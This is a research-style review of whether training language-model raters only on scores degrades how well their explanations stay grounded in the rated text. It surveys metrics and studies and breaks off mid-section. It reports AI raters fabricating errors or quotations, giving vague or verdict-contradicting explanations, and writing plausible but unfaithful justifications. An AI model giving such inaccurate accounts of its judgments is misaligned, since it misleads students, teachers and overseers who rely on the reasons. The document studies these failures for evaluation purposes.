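# Does training models to output scores erode the grounding of their explanations?

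## Scores, explanations and what it means for an explanation to be grounded

Language models now often score texts such as essays, pairs of chatbot answers and mathematical proofs, usually with a few sentences of justification. A *rater* is any language model that assigns a score, grade or verdict to a text. The *score* is the rater's final output, which can be a number, a grade, or a choice between two answers. A choice between two answers is also called a *verdict*. The *explanation* (many papers write "rationale") is the text the rater writes to justify the score, before or after giving it. Developers often train raters by comparing their scores with human scores, without checking the explanations. The worry is that the explanations then come to depend less on the texts they are about.

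Education is the oldest use. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on automated essay scoring back to the 1960s. Texas put 9,690,388 student responses from its spring 2024 reading and language arts tests through a scoring engine, and about 72 per cent of them got their score from the engine alone (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*). In Singapore, the written comments matter more than the number. The education ministry's tool Markly helps teachers give detailed feedback on essays, and *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes a secondary school student improving an assignment with it.

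AI developers use some models to rate the output of others. Such a rater is called a *judge*, and it is also a *reward model* when its scores are used to train another model or select among that model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list three uses for reward models: picking the best of several answers, filtering machine-written training data, and supplying the rewards another model learns from.

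People read explanations of scores for different reasons. A student wants to know what to change, while a teacher who suspects the grade is wrong wants reasons to check against the essay. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as a basis for deciding whether and how to rely on a model's output, and as a way to expose its errors. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) adds that a critique can include suggestions for improvement as well as the reasons for a score. All of these uses depend on the explanation being about the text being scored.

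### Four ways to set up a rater

The cheapest rater is a general-purpose model with a good prompt. The user gives it the marking criteria, the text and perhaps a few marked examples, and it returns a written assessment and a score. The model's weights don't change, so its explanations reflect whatever tendencies it had already learned in training.

Other systems output scores without written explanations. The Texas engine computes features of writing quality and meaning, and it returns scores, confidence values and codes that flag unusual responses. Many essay scorers build on BERT, a language model that, as Jin and colleagues point out, cannot write feedback without an additional component. Reward models often lack explanations too. According to Liu and colleagues, developers usually build them by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a layer that produces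 a single value. Since these systems don't produce explanations, training them to output scores cannot erode the grounding of any. Developers can add a second model that writes reasons for the scores, but nothing guarantees that those reasons reflect how the first model produced the scores.

A developer can also take a language model that already writes and fine-tune it on scores, which means training it further to match human grades. The model can still produce explanations afterwards. Jin and colleagues' essay rater, for instance, writes its feedback first and then the score, in one response. We can ask whether training eroded the explanations of such a model because it can produce them both before and after training.

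A *generative reward model* is a judge that writes a critique and then a verdict, which is used as a reward for training other models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the model is given a question and two answers, writes a comparison, and states which answer it prefers. The verdict may be only a letter in brackets. In the version *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the reward comes from the probability the model assigns to that letter after writing its explanation. A generative reward model can be a prompted general model or a fine-tuned one. If it is fine-tuned on verdicts alone, it is in much the same position as the essay rater.

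### How training changes a rater

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples that pair an input with a target text, which is the output its developers want. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the target a more probable continuation of the input. If the data consist of essays and grades, the target can be a single number, and the model sees no explanations during fine-tuning. In *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned raters on targets that include a rating, an explanation and passages copied from the source, and they discarded machine-written examples whose quotations did not match the source word for word. Such data take more work to produce, since someone has to write or generate the explanations and then check them.

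In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts rather than from supplied correct outputs. A program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an update to the weights makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same input and compares each response's reward with those of the rest of the group. For essays, Jin and colleagues base the score reward on the negative of the gap between the model's score and the human one, so an exact match earns zero and a larger gap earns a lower reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler reward for judges, which is one if the verdict matches the human label and zero if not. Neither formula has a term for the explanation, so the explanation can drift during training.

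*Score-only training* is supervised or reinforcement learning that compares only the score with a target and doesn't check the explanation. The alternative is to add an *explanation reward*, a part of the reward that depends on the quality of the explanation.

Essay-scoring researchers mostly use *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) to test whether training improved the scores. QWK measures agreement between two sets of scores, corrected for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random. QWK equals one minus the ratio of the average squared disagreement between the two markers to the average squared disagreement they would have if someone shuffled one marker's scores at random. Because disagreements are squared, a few large ones can lower QWK more than many small ones.

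Suppose a teacher gives four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 marks. A rater that gives 0, 1, 2 and 2 has a QWK of 0.875. A rater that gives 0, 1, 2 and 0 also matches the teacher on three of the four answers, but its QWK is 0.1.

QWK has known weaknesses. Human markers make mistakes, so even a scorer that knew every essay's true quality would get a QWK below 1 against their grades, as Uto (2026) shows formally in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, warn that QWK can mislead depending on the size of the dataset, the spread of grades and the length of the scale. A more basic limit for this report is that QWK compares only scores, so a rater could replace every explanation with gibberish without changing its QWK.

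### One student answer and four explanations

"Good explanation" can mean several things, and they come apart. Take an invented science question worth three marks: a metal spoon and a wooden spoon have lain in the same drawer all night, so why does the metal one feel colder? The mark scheme gives one mark for the point that metal conducts heat quickly, one for the point that heat leaves the hand, and one for the point that both spoons are at the same temperature. A student writes:

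> The metal spoon is colder than the wooden one because metal lets heat move through it fast. It takes the heat out of your hand.

A rater gives this 2 out of 3, which is fair. Now consider four explanations it might attach to that grade.

*"The student knows that metal carries heat quickly and that heat leaves the hand, but loses a mark for writing that wood makes its own heat."* The student did not write that wood makes its own heat. An explanation is *grounded* if a reader can find its claims about the rated text in that text, or infer them from it, so this one is not grounded. However, it is consistent with a grade of 2, and a busy teacher would probably miss the error.

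*"The student believes the metal spoon really is colder. That is the very misconception the question tests for, and the answer deserves no marks."* The claim about the student's belief is accurate. The trouble is the 2 sitting next to it. *Rationale-score consistency* asks whether the explanation, taken at its word, supports the score that comes with it, and an argument for zero does not support a 2. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) treats this property, under the name critique-verdict consistency, as separate from whether the verdict is accurate. (Wang and colleagues use the confusingly similar name "Rationale Consistency" for something else, namely the share of human raters' specific reasons that the model's explanation also gives. *Human-reason recall* is a clearer name for that.)

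*"Two marks, because the words 'heat' and 'hand' appear. The word 'temperature' does not."* This explanation describes the answer correctly and leads to the right score. It may even accurately describe how a crude rater that counts keywords chose the score. But no teacher would accept it as a reason for a grade, so it is not *plausible*, meaning convincing to a human reader.

An explanation can look grounded, plausible and consistent with the score without being *faithful*, which means reflecting what determined the score. Suppose a rater gives an answer 2 and explains: "The student explains that metal lets heat through fast and that heat leaves the hand. The missing mark is for thinking that the metal spoon is colder, when both are at the same temperature." If the rater gives 2 to nearly every answer of about this length, including nonsense, this explanation is not faithful.

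Nobody could detect that last failure just by reading the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility and argue that human judges can only measure plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Testing for faithfulness requires an intervention, such as changing the student's answer and checking whether the rater's score changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it encourages unwarranted trust. Their example is a court that reads a model's prediction of reoffending and mistakes the attached reasons for the real ones. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly argues that language-model research has put too much weight on plausibility, and suggests that training on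 human feedback may work against faithful explanations.

Grounded and faithful are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses "faithful" for both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes this inconsistency, noting that some authors mean that the output is true to the user's input, while others mean that the reasoning shown is true to the model's internal process. Hsu and colleagues, for example, use "faithfulness" for whether a response is factually correct given its context, which is close to what "grounded" means here. The two properties are independent. For example, the rater that complained about wood making its own heat might have misread the answer and deducted the mark for that reason, in which case its explanation would be faithful but not grounded.

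### Fabricated references and vague explanations

An explanation can lose touch with the text in two ways. The remark about wood is a *fabricated reference*: a quotation, event, error or feature that the explanation attributes to the text and that is not there. But the rater could also have written this: *"A good answer that shows some understanding but could be more complete."*

Everything in that sentence is true, but it would also fit half the answers in the class. A *vague explanation* names no checkable feature of the text. When two answers are being compared, a typical example is "B is more detailed". The student learns nothing from a vague explanation, and a teacher who doubts the grade has nothing to check against the text.

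Researchers have started to build this distinction into their tools. *EnGRICH* (2026) breaks critiques into single claims, and its instructions list concrete claims, vague praise and unsupported assertions as separate items to keep. When Wang and colleagues check whether a model has given the same reason as a human rater, they give no credit if the model states the reason only generically, without pointing to a place in the answer.

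The distinction matters because fixing one failure can cause the other. A rater that stops mentioning specifics will never misquote the text, so if we count only fabricated references, vaguer explanations will look like an improvement. Quoting the text helps because a program can check whether the quoted words occur in it. An *extractive rationale*, which consists only of spans copied from the text, cannot contain an invented quotation, but it can contain an irrelevant one. For example, the student's words "metal lets heat move through it fast" are real, but they are not evidence of a spelling problem.

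### Before and after training

More precisely, the question is whether a model's explanations contain more fabricated references, or fewer checkable claims, after training on scores alone than before it. To test this, the model rates the same texts and explains its ratings under the same prompt before and after the training. The training data should include none of these texts.

The measurement before training is easy to leave out, but the comparison shows very little without it. Suppose 30 of every 100 explanations from a trained rater contain something that isn't in the text. If the starting model's figure was 10, training made the explanations less grounded. If it was 30, training didn't change the rate, and if it was 45, the explanations became better grounded. Jin and colleagues include this baseline in their design as "Step 0", the model before any training on essays.

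Comparing a score-trained model with a different model can't show whether training eroded its explanations. A larger prompted model may write better explanations than a small fine-tuned one simply because it is larger. Training two copies of the same model, one on scores alone and one with an explanation reward as well, shows what the explanation reward adds, but not whether training on scores eroded anything. The score-only copy's explanations may be unchanged while the other copy's have improved.

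Training changes the scores, as intended, and an explanation for a 1 will mention different things from an explanation for a 3. Some of the difference between explanations before and after training may therefore come from the change in scores alone. One way to separate the effects is to compare explanations only for texts that got the same score both times. If the rater had given the spoon answer a 2 both before and after training, a change in score couldn't explain a move from naming the student's misconception to saying the answer "could be more complete".

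## Checking an explanation against the rated text

Comparing explanations before and after training requires a way to score them. Extractive rationales, which consist of words selected from the original text, are the easiest to score because a program can locate each word in that text and compare the selection with what a person would have picked. Explanations in ordinary sentences mix quotation with paraphrase and opinion, so someone has to identify the claims before checking them.

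### Overlap with evidence that people marked

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. The tasks include deciding whether a film review is positive and whether a source supports or refutes a claim. The model gives an answer and selects its evidence, and a program compares the selection with the human marks.

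The simplest way to compare the text a model selects with the text people marked is *token F1*. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Precision is the share of the model's selected tokens that people also marked, and recall is the share of the human-marked tokens that the model selected. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. ERASER also measures span overlap, which is the number of tokens shared by a model-selected passage and a human-marked one, divided by the number that appear in either. The selected passage counts as a match if this ratio is above 0.5.

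The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model selects eight words and a person marks ten, with six words in common. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and token F1 is 0.67, but the span overlap is 6/12, so the passage doesn't count as a match.

People don't fully agree either. In ERASER, token F1 between annotators ranged from 0.62 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 on fact-checking, so the right comparison for a model's score on these tasks is the human figure, not 1.

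Both measures show agreement with humans, but a model can do well on part of them using simple shortcuts. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked models to highlight the parts of Wikipedia articles that were relevant to a search query. On one collection, Llama 3.1 8B highlighted more than half of the article in about 81 per cent of cases, which gave it a recall of 0.71, but its precision was only 0.52. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark about contradictions between biomedical abstracts, reports a similar problem with written explanations. A fixed template got almost perfect overlap on the required details but produced weak explanations.

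ERASER also includes an early comparison relevant to score-only training. DeYoung and colleagues trained a two-part model in which one part selects words and the other predicts the answer from those words alone. They trained one version on answers and human-marked evidence, and another on answers only. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the two versions answered about equally well (0.917 and 0.903), but token F1 for the evidence was 0.692 with evidence training and 0.379 without it. On film reviews, token F1 was slightly higher without evidence training (0.322 against 0.285). The models were small and predate the current generation, and DeYoung and colleagues report no figures from before training.

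### Effect on the prediction

Two more of ERASER's measures need no human marks. Let *m(x)* be the probability the model gives to its chosen answer when it reads the whole text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale:

> comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
>
> sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when the model sees only the rationale. A lower sufficiency score is better because it means the rationale alone was nearly enough for the model to reach the same answer.

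Suppose a rater assigns a probability of 0.80 to a grade of 2 for the student's answer about the spoons, and its rationale is the words about heat moving through metal and out of the hand. If the probability drops to 0.30 when those words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.50. If the probability is 0.75 when only those words are kept, sufficiency is 0.05.

These measures test whether the selected words affected the prediction, which is part of faithfulness. Their results can differ from how well the selected words agree with human marks. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by the model's internal attention weights and by LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by varying the input. The attention ranking agreed better with human marks (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but removing LIME's top words had more effect on the prediction (a comprehensiveness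 of 0.187 against 0.129).

One weakness is that a rater may favour a grade whatever it reads. If it would give a 2 to a blank page, almost any rationale will look sufficient. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, use versions of both measures that correct for this. They first turn sufficiency around so that higher is better:

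> Suff(r) = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r))
>
> normalised sufficiency = (Suff(r) − Suff(blank)) ÷ (1 − Suff(blank))

A rationale that does no better than a blank page gets 0. In the spoon example, Suff(r) is 0.95. If the rater gives a blank page a 0.40 probability of grade 2, then Suff(blank) is 0.60 and the normalised value is 0.35 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.88.

Neither version can detect a fabricated reference, since an extractive rationale cannot contain one.

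### Benchmarks since ERASER

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still presents ERASER's overlap measures as a way to score plausibility. The models being tested have changed, however. Many of ERASER's models selected words by position, whereas a chatbot has to write the evidence out again and can miscopy it.

*SEER* (2025), a benchmark on finding the words in a text that express emotion, begins by testing whether a model can reproduce a text without changes. Llama 3.2 1B did so 73 per cent of the time and the 3B version 99 per cent, while Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest of the three, made no mistakes. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) tests whether models can return exact passages that answer a question about research papers. In 53 of its 100 pairs of a question and a text, the text contains no relevant passage, so the model should quote nothing. Such cases would be useful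 in tests of raters, because a rater told to provide evidence may quote something irrelevant when there is none.

*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) presents a dataset of 186 Czech and Slovak claims, each with a source text and evidence marked by two people. Token F1 between the two people was only 48 out of 100. Two of the models scored higher against one of the annotators, at 55 and 56, but these scores exclude every case where a model failed to produce valid evidence, and those may well have been the harder cases.

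### Matching quotations

Exact matching is the simplest check that works on ordinary written explanations. A program takes each quotation from the explanation, searches for it in the rated text, and reports the share of quotations it finds. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

Checking for an exact match with the rated text is a strict test. Jarolím and colleagues told their models to copy evidence word for word but did not technically force them to. The worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave invalid output for 61.8 per cent of the samples. We can't read this as the rate at which the model made up evidence, because a passage with one altered word fails the check just as a made-up passage does.

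Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences between a quotation and the text. The program finds the passage most similar to the quotation, calculates a similarity percentage, and accepts the quotation if the percentage is above a threshold. Fewer quotations are rejected when the threshold is lower. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) describes a model that extracts facts from climate papers along with supporting passages. At a threshold of 80 per cent, 7.7 per cent of the passages counted as hallucinated, compared with 6.1 per cent at a threshold of 70 per cent.

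In that case, the handling of the source text mattered more than the threshold. When the researchers left out passages about tables and figures, the rate at the 80 per cent threshold dropped from 7.7 to 1.4 per cent. Many of the missing "quotations" plausibly came from material that the software had not converted cleanly into text. The same could happen with scanned essays or handwritten exam answers, where a rater might quote the student correctly and still fail the check.

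Fuzzy matching can also accept a misquotation that reverses the student's point. Suppose our student wrote "metal lets heat move through it fast" and a rater quotes it as "metal lets heat move through it slow". Only 4 of the 36 characters differ, so the similarity is 89 per cent and the quotation passes an 80 per cent threshold.

Neither kind of matching can check a paraphrase. If a rater writes, without quotation marks, that the student believes wood makes its own heat, a quotation checker has nothing to search for.

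### Checking claims one at a time

For paraphrase we need to compare meanings. *Entailment* models do this: they take two pieces of text and classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. The last category is "neutral". To check an explanation, we split it into claims and test each one against the rated text. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucination, gives the usual formula, although it uses a general language model for the checking:

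> faithfulness score = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims

("Faithfulness" here means something close to grounding.)

In *HalluScan*, the checking model may use general knowledge as well as the text provided. That makes sense for checking facts, but not for checking whether a rater's explanation matches the rated text. "The student explains that metal is a good conductor" is false if the student never explained it, even though metal is a good conductor. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which is about reviewing machine-written feedback, distinguishes feedback that conflicts with the student's submission or the assignment, feedback that contradicts itself, and feedback that gets the subject's facts wrong. A grounding check looks for conflicts with the submission, and a checker that also uses outside facts will mix them with factual errors.

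Raters also often write about what is missing, which is harder to check. "The student does not mention temperature" is a checkable claim, but no sentence in the answer states it, so the checker has to read the whole answer to confirm it instead of finding one supporting sentence. Opinions are also difficult because it isn't obvious whether "the answer is well organised" follows from an essay, and different checkers may treat it differently.

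The share of supported claims also rewards short explanations, since a rater that makes only one, easily supported claim gets a perfect score. Reporting the number of supported claims alongside the share would reveal this.

### Giving a second model a list

A checklist tests whether an explanation contains what it should. A second model reads the explanation and answers questions such as whether it identifies the student's misconception. One checklist for essay feedback has 166 items. Human-reason recall similarly checks whether the explanation includes the reasons human raters gave.

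Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, make explanations easier to check by planting the errors themselves. They had GPT-4o write two answers to each question, one correct and one with a single known type of flaw, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. A judge then compares the answers and explains its choice. If the choice is correct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks whether the explanation identifies the relevant error or point of comparison, or only restates the verdict. This directly tests for vague explanations, and because the researchers know where the flaw is, they don't need human raters to have noticed it.

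An explanation that identifies the planted error and adds two that don't exist would still pass, because the check doesn't detect fabricated references. The second model can also make mistakes, so Li and colleagues compared its decisions with human annotations on 120 explanations.

### One explanation, eight results

Suppose a rater gives the spoon answer 2 out of 3 with this explanation:

1. The student writes that "metal lets heat move through it fast".
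2. The student adds that it "takes heat out of your hand".
3. The student thinks the metal spoon is colder.
4. The student also writes that "wood makes its own heat".
5. The answer could be more complete.

The first three claims are accurate, although the second quotation leaves out "the". The fourth is a fabricated reference and the fifth is vague. Suppose also that a teacher has marked three passages in the answer as evidence: "The metal spoon is colder", "metal lets heat move through it fast" and "takes the heat out of your hand". Together they contain 19 words.

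| Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | Quoted words found in the answer, and the teacher's 19 words | 0.81 |
| Span overlap (F1) | Quoted passages found in the answer, and the teacher's three passages | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness | Probability of a 2 with and without the quoted words (0.80 and 0.30, as above) | 0.50 |
| Exact matching | Three quotations and the answer | 1 of 3 found |
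| Fuzzy matching at 80 per cent | Three quotations and the answer | 2 of 3 found |
| Contradiction check | Five claims and the answer | 0 of 5 contradicted |
| Entailment check | Five claims and the answer | 3 of 5 supported |
| Checklist | Three expected points (heat moves fast in metal, heat leaves the hand, the misconception) and the explanation | 3 of 3 present |

The token F1 of 0.81 excludes the invented quotation. The quotation has no position in the student's answer, so a program that only compares positions drops it. If we count its five words as wrong selections, token F1 falls to 0.70.

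The contradiction check detects no problem because the student never mentions where wood gets its heat. The fabricated claim is absent from the answer but doesn't contradict it, so a correct entailment model would label it neutral. An evaluation that reports only contradictions would miss the fabrication.

Suppose training cuts the explanation down to its first sentence. Exact matching and the entailment check both improve to 1 of 1, but the checklist result drops to 1 of 3. If only the last sentence remains, there are no quotations to match and no contradictions, and the checklist result is 0 of 3. For a before-and-after comparison, it seems best to use both an entailment check and a checklist, since the entailment check can find fabricated references and the checklist can find vagueness.

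### How raters do without score training

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs*, studied short comments that university students wrote about what had confused or interested them in a lecture. General-purpose models with no extra training for the task scored each comment from 1 (vague) to 4 (specific). The best model reached a QWK of 0.624 against human scores, a little below the 0.658 of a small model trained on such scores.

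Elaraby and Litman then examined the explanations that one rater, a Mistral model, wrote before its scores. An entailment model labelled 5.48 per cent of them as contradicting the student's comment. Elaraby and Litman conclude that the explanations are faithful to the input, and some of the flagged cases look like errors by the entailment model. In one, a student was confused about using a calculator to solve matrices. The explanation correctly mentioned both and said that the student gave no details, but the entailment model labelled it a contradiction.

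However, the paper doesn't report how many explanations were neutral, so 5.48 per cent can't be read as the rate of fabricated references. In one of the paper's examples, a student wrote about not knowing which equations belonged in which sections of "the WDM", and the explanation expanded this to "Worked Distributed Model", which the student had not written. The addition doesn't contradict the comment, so a count of contradictions could easily exclude it. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that this rater seldom contradicted what the student wrote.

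Saha and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini six examples of highlighted articles, with no further training, and had it copy out the relevant parts of articles that people had already judged relevant. About 70 per cent of the 14,574 outputs contained fewer than 10 characters that were not in the article. About 11 per cent contained 100 or more, roughly a sentence. The researchers don't consider invented text a significant concern here.

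The paper's matching method may be too generous. It looks for the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the gaps can be any length, a long article contains the letters of almost any short sentence in the right order. So if the program matched single characters, as the paper's description suggests, it could have accepted some invented sentences. Searching for unbroken passages would be a better test.

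Li and colleagues' results are more informative about vagueness. They used 245 difficult comparisons, each of which at least one of their seven judges had got wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its explanation identified the relevant error or criterion 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. So more than half of Flash's correct verdicts came with an explanation that didn't give the reason, even though the model hadn't been trained on verdicts for this study.

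Prompted models are also uneven at picking out the words that people consider important. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave models a text with its correct label and asked for a set number of words that justified the label. On a fact-checking task, GPT-4 Turbo got a token F1 of 43 out of 100. Words chosen at random got 34, and three smaller models got between 21 and 29. Fine-tuning the smaller models on labels had mixed effects. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 43 to 30 on one task and rose from 29 to 33 on another. These models are old now, but the random baseline is worth copying, because without it a score of 29 could be mistaken for partial success.

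Counts of invented errors in ordinary written explanations are harder to find. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that judges may misdescribe the responses they rate and fabricate flaws in them, but it gives no rate. The percentages from Elaraby and Litman, Saha and colleagues, and Jarolím and colleagues measure contradictions, unmatched characters and invalid copies respectively, so we can't average them into a typical rate of fabrication.

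### Similarity to a human explanation

Another approach is to compare the model's explanation with one that a human rater wrote for the same text. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) did this for 30 emails that American college students wrote in Chinese. Seven models scored the emails after seeing a few examples. The researchers converted each explanation into a long list of numbers (an *embedding*) that represents its meaning, then calculated the *cosine similarity* between the model's list and the human's. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when treated as directions in space, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

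When the model and the human gave the same score, average similarity ranged from 0.43 for GPT-4 to 0.60 for OpenAI's o1. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the scores differed by one point, although for one of the six this is based on a single email. These results, from the paper's own tables, contradict its discussion section, which states that similarity was consistently higher when the scores matched. GPT-4o agreed best with this human rater's scores, with a QWK of 0.86, but its average similarity on matching scores was only 0.45, while o1 had the highest similarity and a QWK of 0.66. Most of these groups contained between 10 and 19 emails, so the differences may be noise, but they don't support the idea that better scoring goes with more human-like explanations.

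Even a strong correlation wouldn't measure grounding, because the calculation doesn't use the student's text. Suppose a teacher writes "clear answer, some grammar errors" about an email, and a model writes "a clear response with a few grammatical mistakes". The similarity will be high, even if the model would have written the same about any email. If the model instead describes two real errors that the teacher didn't mention, the similarity may be low although the explanation is well grounded. An invented error can also closely match a real one in wording and topic.

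The way the researchers prepared the texts makes this study even less suitable for checking grounding. Before comparing explanations, they removed all characters outside the basic English set. The students wrote in Chinese, so this also removed any Chinese words that a rater quoted as evidence. The researchers then removed common words using a standard list that includes "not" and "no", which can make "not clear" identical to "clear".

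Comparing each model explanation with the human explanation of a *different* email would be a simple control to show how much of the similarity depends on the particular text. If the similarity hardly drops, the measure mostly reflects the general style of explanations for this kind of task.

### Real evidence that experts can't use

Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They used two techniques to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that yields the same prediction on its own and whose removal changes the prediction. ISR tries several ways of ranking words and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

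MaRC did very well on the automatic measures, with a normalised sufficiency of 0.61 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.78. Words chosen at random scored 0.25 and 0.45, and ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62.

A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to reach it. MaRC's passages met neither criterion in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's met neither in nine. Although all the passages would pass a quotation check, many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates and section numbers.

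A second expert had marked evidence in the same ten cases by hand, choosing whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages that kept the order of events. These selections were still shorter than MaRC's, at 3,959 tokens against 5,183, but their words were grouped differently. Token F1 would capture some of that difference, but it counts each shared word separately, so scattered matching nouns can score fairly well without forming a readable statement.

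The study is small, and one expert made all the judgments of support and sufficiency. The techniques also extracted evidence from a classifier that can't write, so we can't infer from the results how often a language model would choose such useless fragments when asked to quote. The results still show that a rationale can have a large measured effect on a prediction yet give an expert no reason to accept it.

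Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the expert's job. On sufficiency, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the expert most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (like QWK, but without the extra penalty for large disagreements). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to substantial.

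## Testing whether the explanation and the score belong together

An explanation can describe the rated text accurately and still have little to do with the score. It may fail to support the score, which readers can see by comparing the two. Or it may support the score but have played no part in producing it. Researchers test for this by changing the explanation and seeing whether the score changes too.

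### Reading the explanation and the score together

To check many explanations, researchers give each explanation and its verdict to a second model, the auditor, and ask whether the explanation supports the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a judge decides whether an answer meets one item in a marking scheme. A verdict of "true" counts as consistent only if the explanation supports every required part of the item, while for "false" the explanation only has to show that one part is missing, contradicted or insufficient. For scores from 0 to 10, the auditor accepts any number that reasonably sums up the explanation, so "half satisfied" could go with a 5 or a 6. In either case, an explanation too vague to support the verdict or score counts as inconsistent.

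This rule lets the audit catch vague explanations but doesn't separate them from contradictions. Jin and Chen (2026) label the two separately in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They had five models decide whether short Python programs met a written requirement. The programs came from three collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), with a correct and a buggy version for each of more than 700 tasks. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. GPT-4o, which was instructed not to judge the code itself, then labelled each pair of verdict and explanation "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear".

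Jin and Chen report how many explanations were contradictory or unclear, but not their share of the total. On MBPP, when the prompt asked for an explanation but no fix, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 141 such explanations and GPT-4o produced 10. The study's error percentages imply that MBPP supplied a little over 1,000 programs, so these counts are roughly 13 per cent and 1 per cent. Asking for a fix as well raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's count from 60 to 89 but lowered Gemini's to 97. On QuixBugs, which has only 80 programs, the count for Mistral Small 3.1 rose from 2 to 18. GPT-4o's counts may be too low, since GPT-4o was also the auditor and may have been more lenient towards its own writing.

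GPT-4o's and Gemini's contradictions went mostly in opposite directions. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, 93 per cent were rejections with an explanation that read like approval. Of Gemini's 147, 88 per cent were approvals with an explanation that described defects. If the contradiction counts and the totals for inconsistent explanations cover the same outputs, almost all of GPT-4o's 63 inconsistent explanations were contradictions, while more than half of Gemini's 313 were merely unclear, a difference that a single inconsistency rate would hide.

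The models gave their verdicts before their explanations, which may account for some of the contradictions, since a model that found a bug while explaining its "yes" had already answered. The text of the explanation came too late to influence the verdict, but asking for an explanation did influence it. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26 per cent of the correct HumanEval programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 59 per cent when it also had to explain. Researchers who compare a rater's scores before and after training should therefore ask for explanations in both tests or in neither.

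A rater's explanation can also mention an error that its score does not reflect. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) looked at cases where a rater had scored an answer with a planted error as highly as the original answer. In some of these cases, the explanation mentioned the error.

### Editing the explanation and scoring again

Many explanations can support the same score, so an explanation's consistency with the score is weak evidence that it affected the score. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges that checked whether outputs followed instructions reached the same verdict in more than 99 per cent of repeated runs, but their reasoning was much less stable.

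ERASER tests influence on a prediction by deleting words from the input. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, leave the input alone and edit the rater's explanation. Their rater *M* receives a source *x*, such as a news article, a text *y* that another system wrote from it, and a criterion *c*, such as coherence. It returns a list of errors and a score *s* from 1 to 5:

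> s, {(t₁, e₁, a₁), …, (tₙ, eₙ, aₙ)} = M(x, y, c)

Each error consists of a passage *t*, a written explanation *e* of what is wrong with it, and a severity *a* from 1 to 5. For example, *t* could be a summary's claim that Indonesia's economy was growing at its slowest pace since 2009, *e* the comment that the article doesn't support this, and *a* a severity of 4. The rater writes the list before the score, so the list can influence the score. The experimenters then edit the list and have the same model generate a new score *s′*:

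> s′ ~ M(s | x, y, c, edited list)

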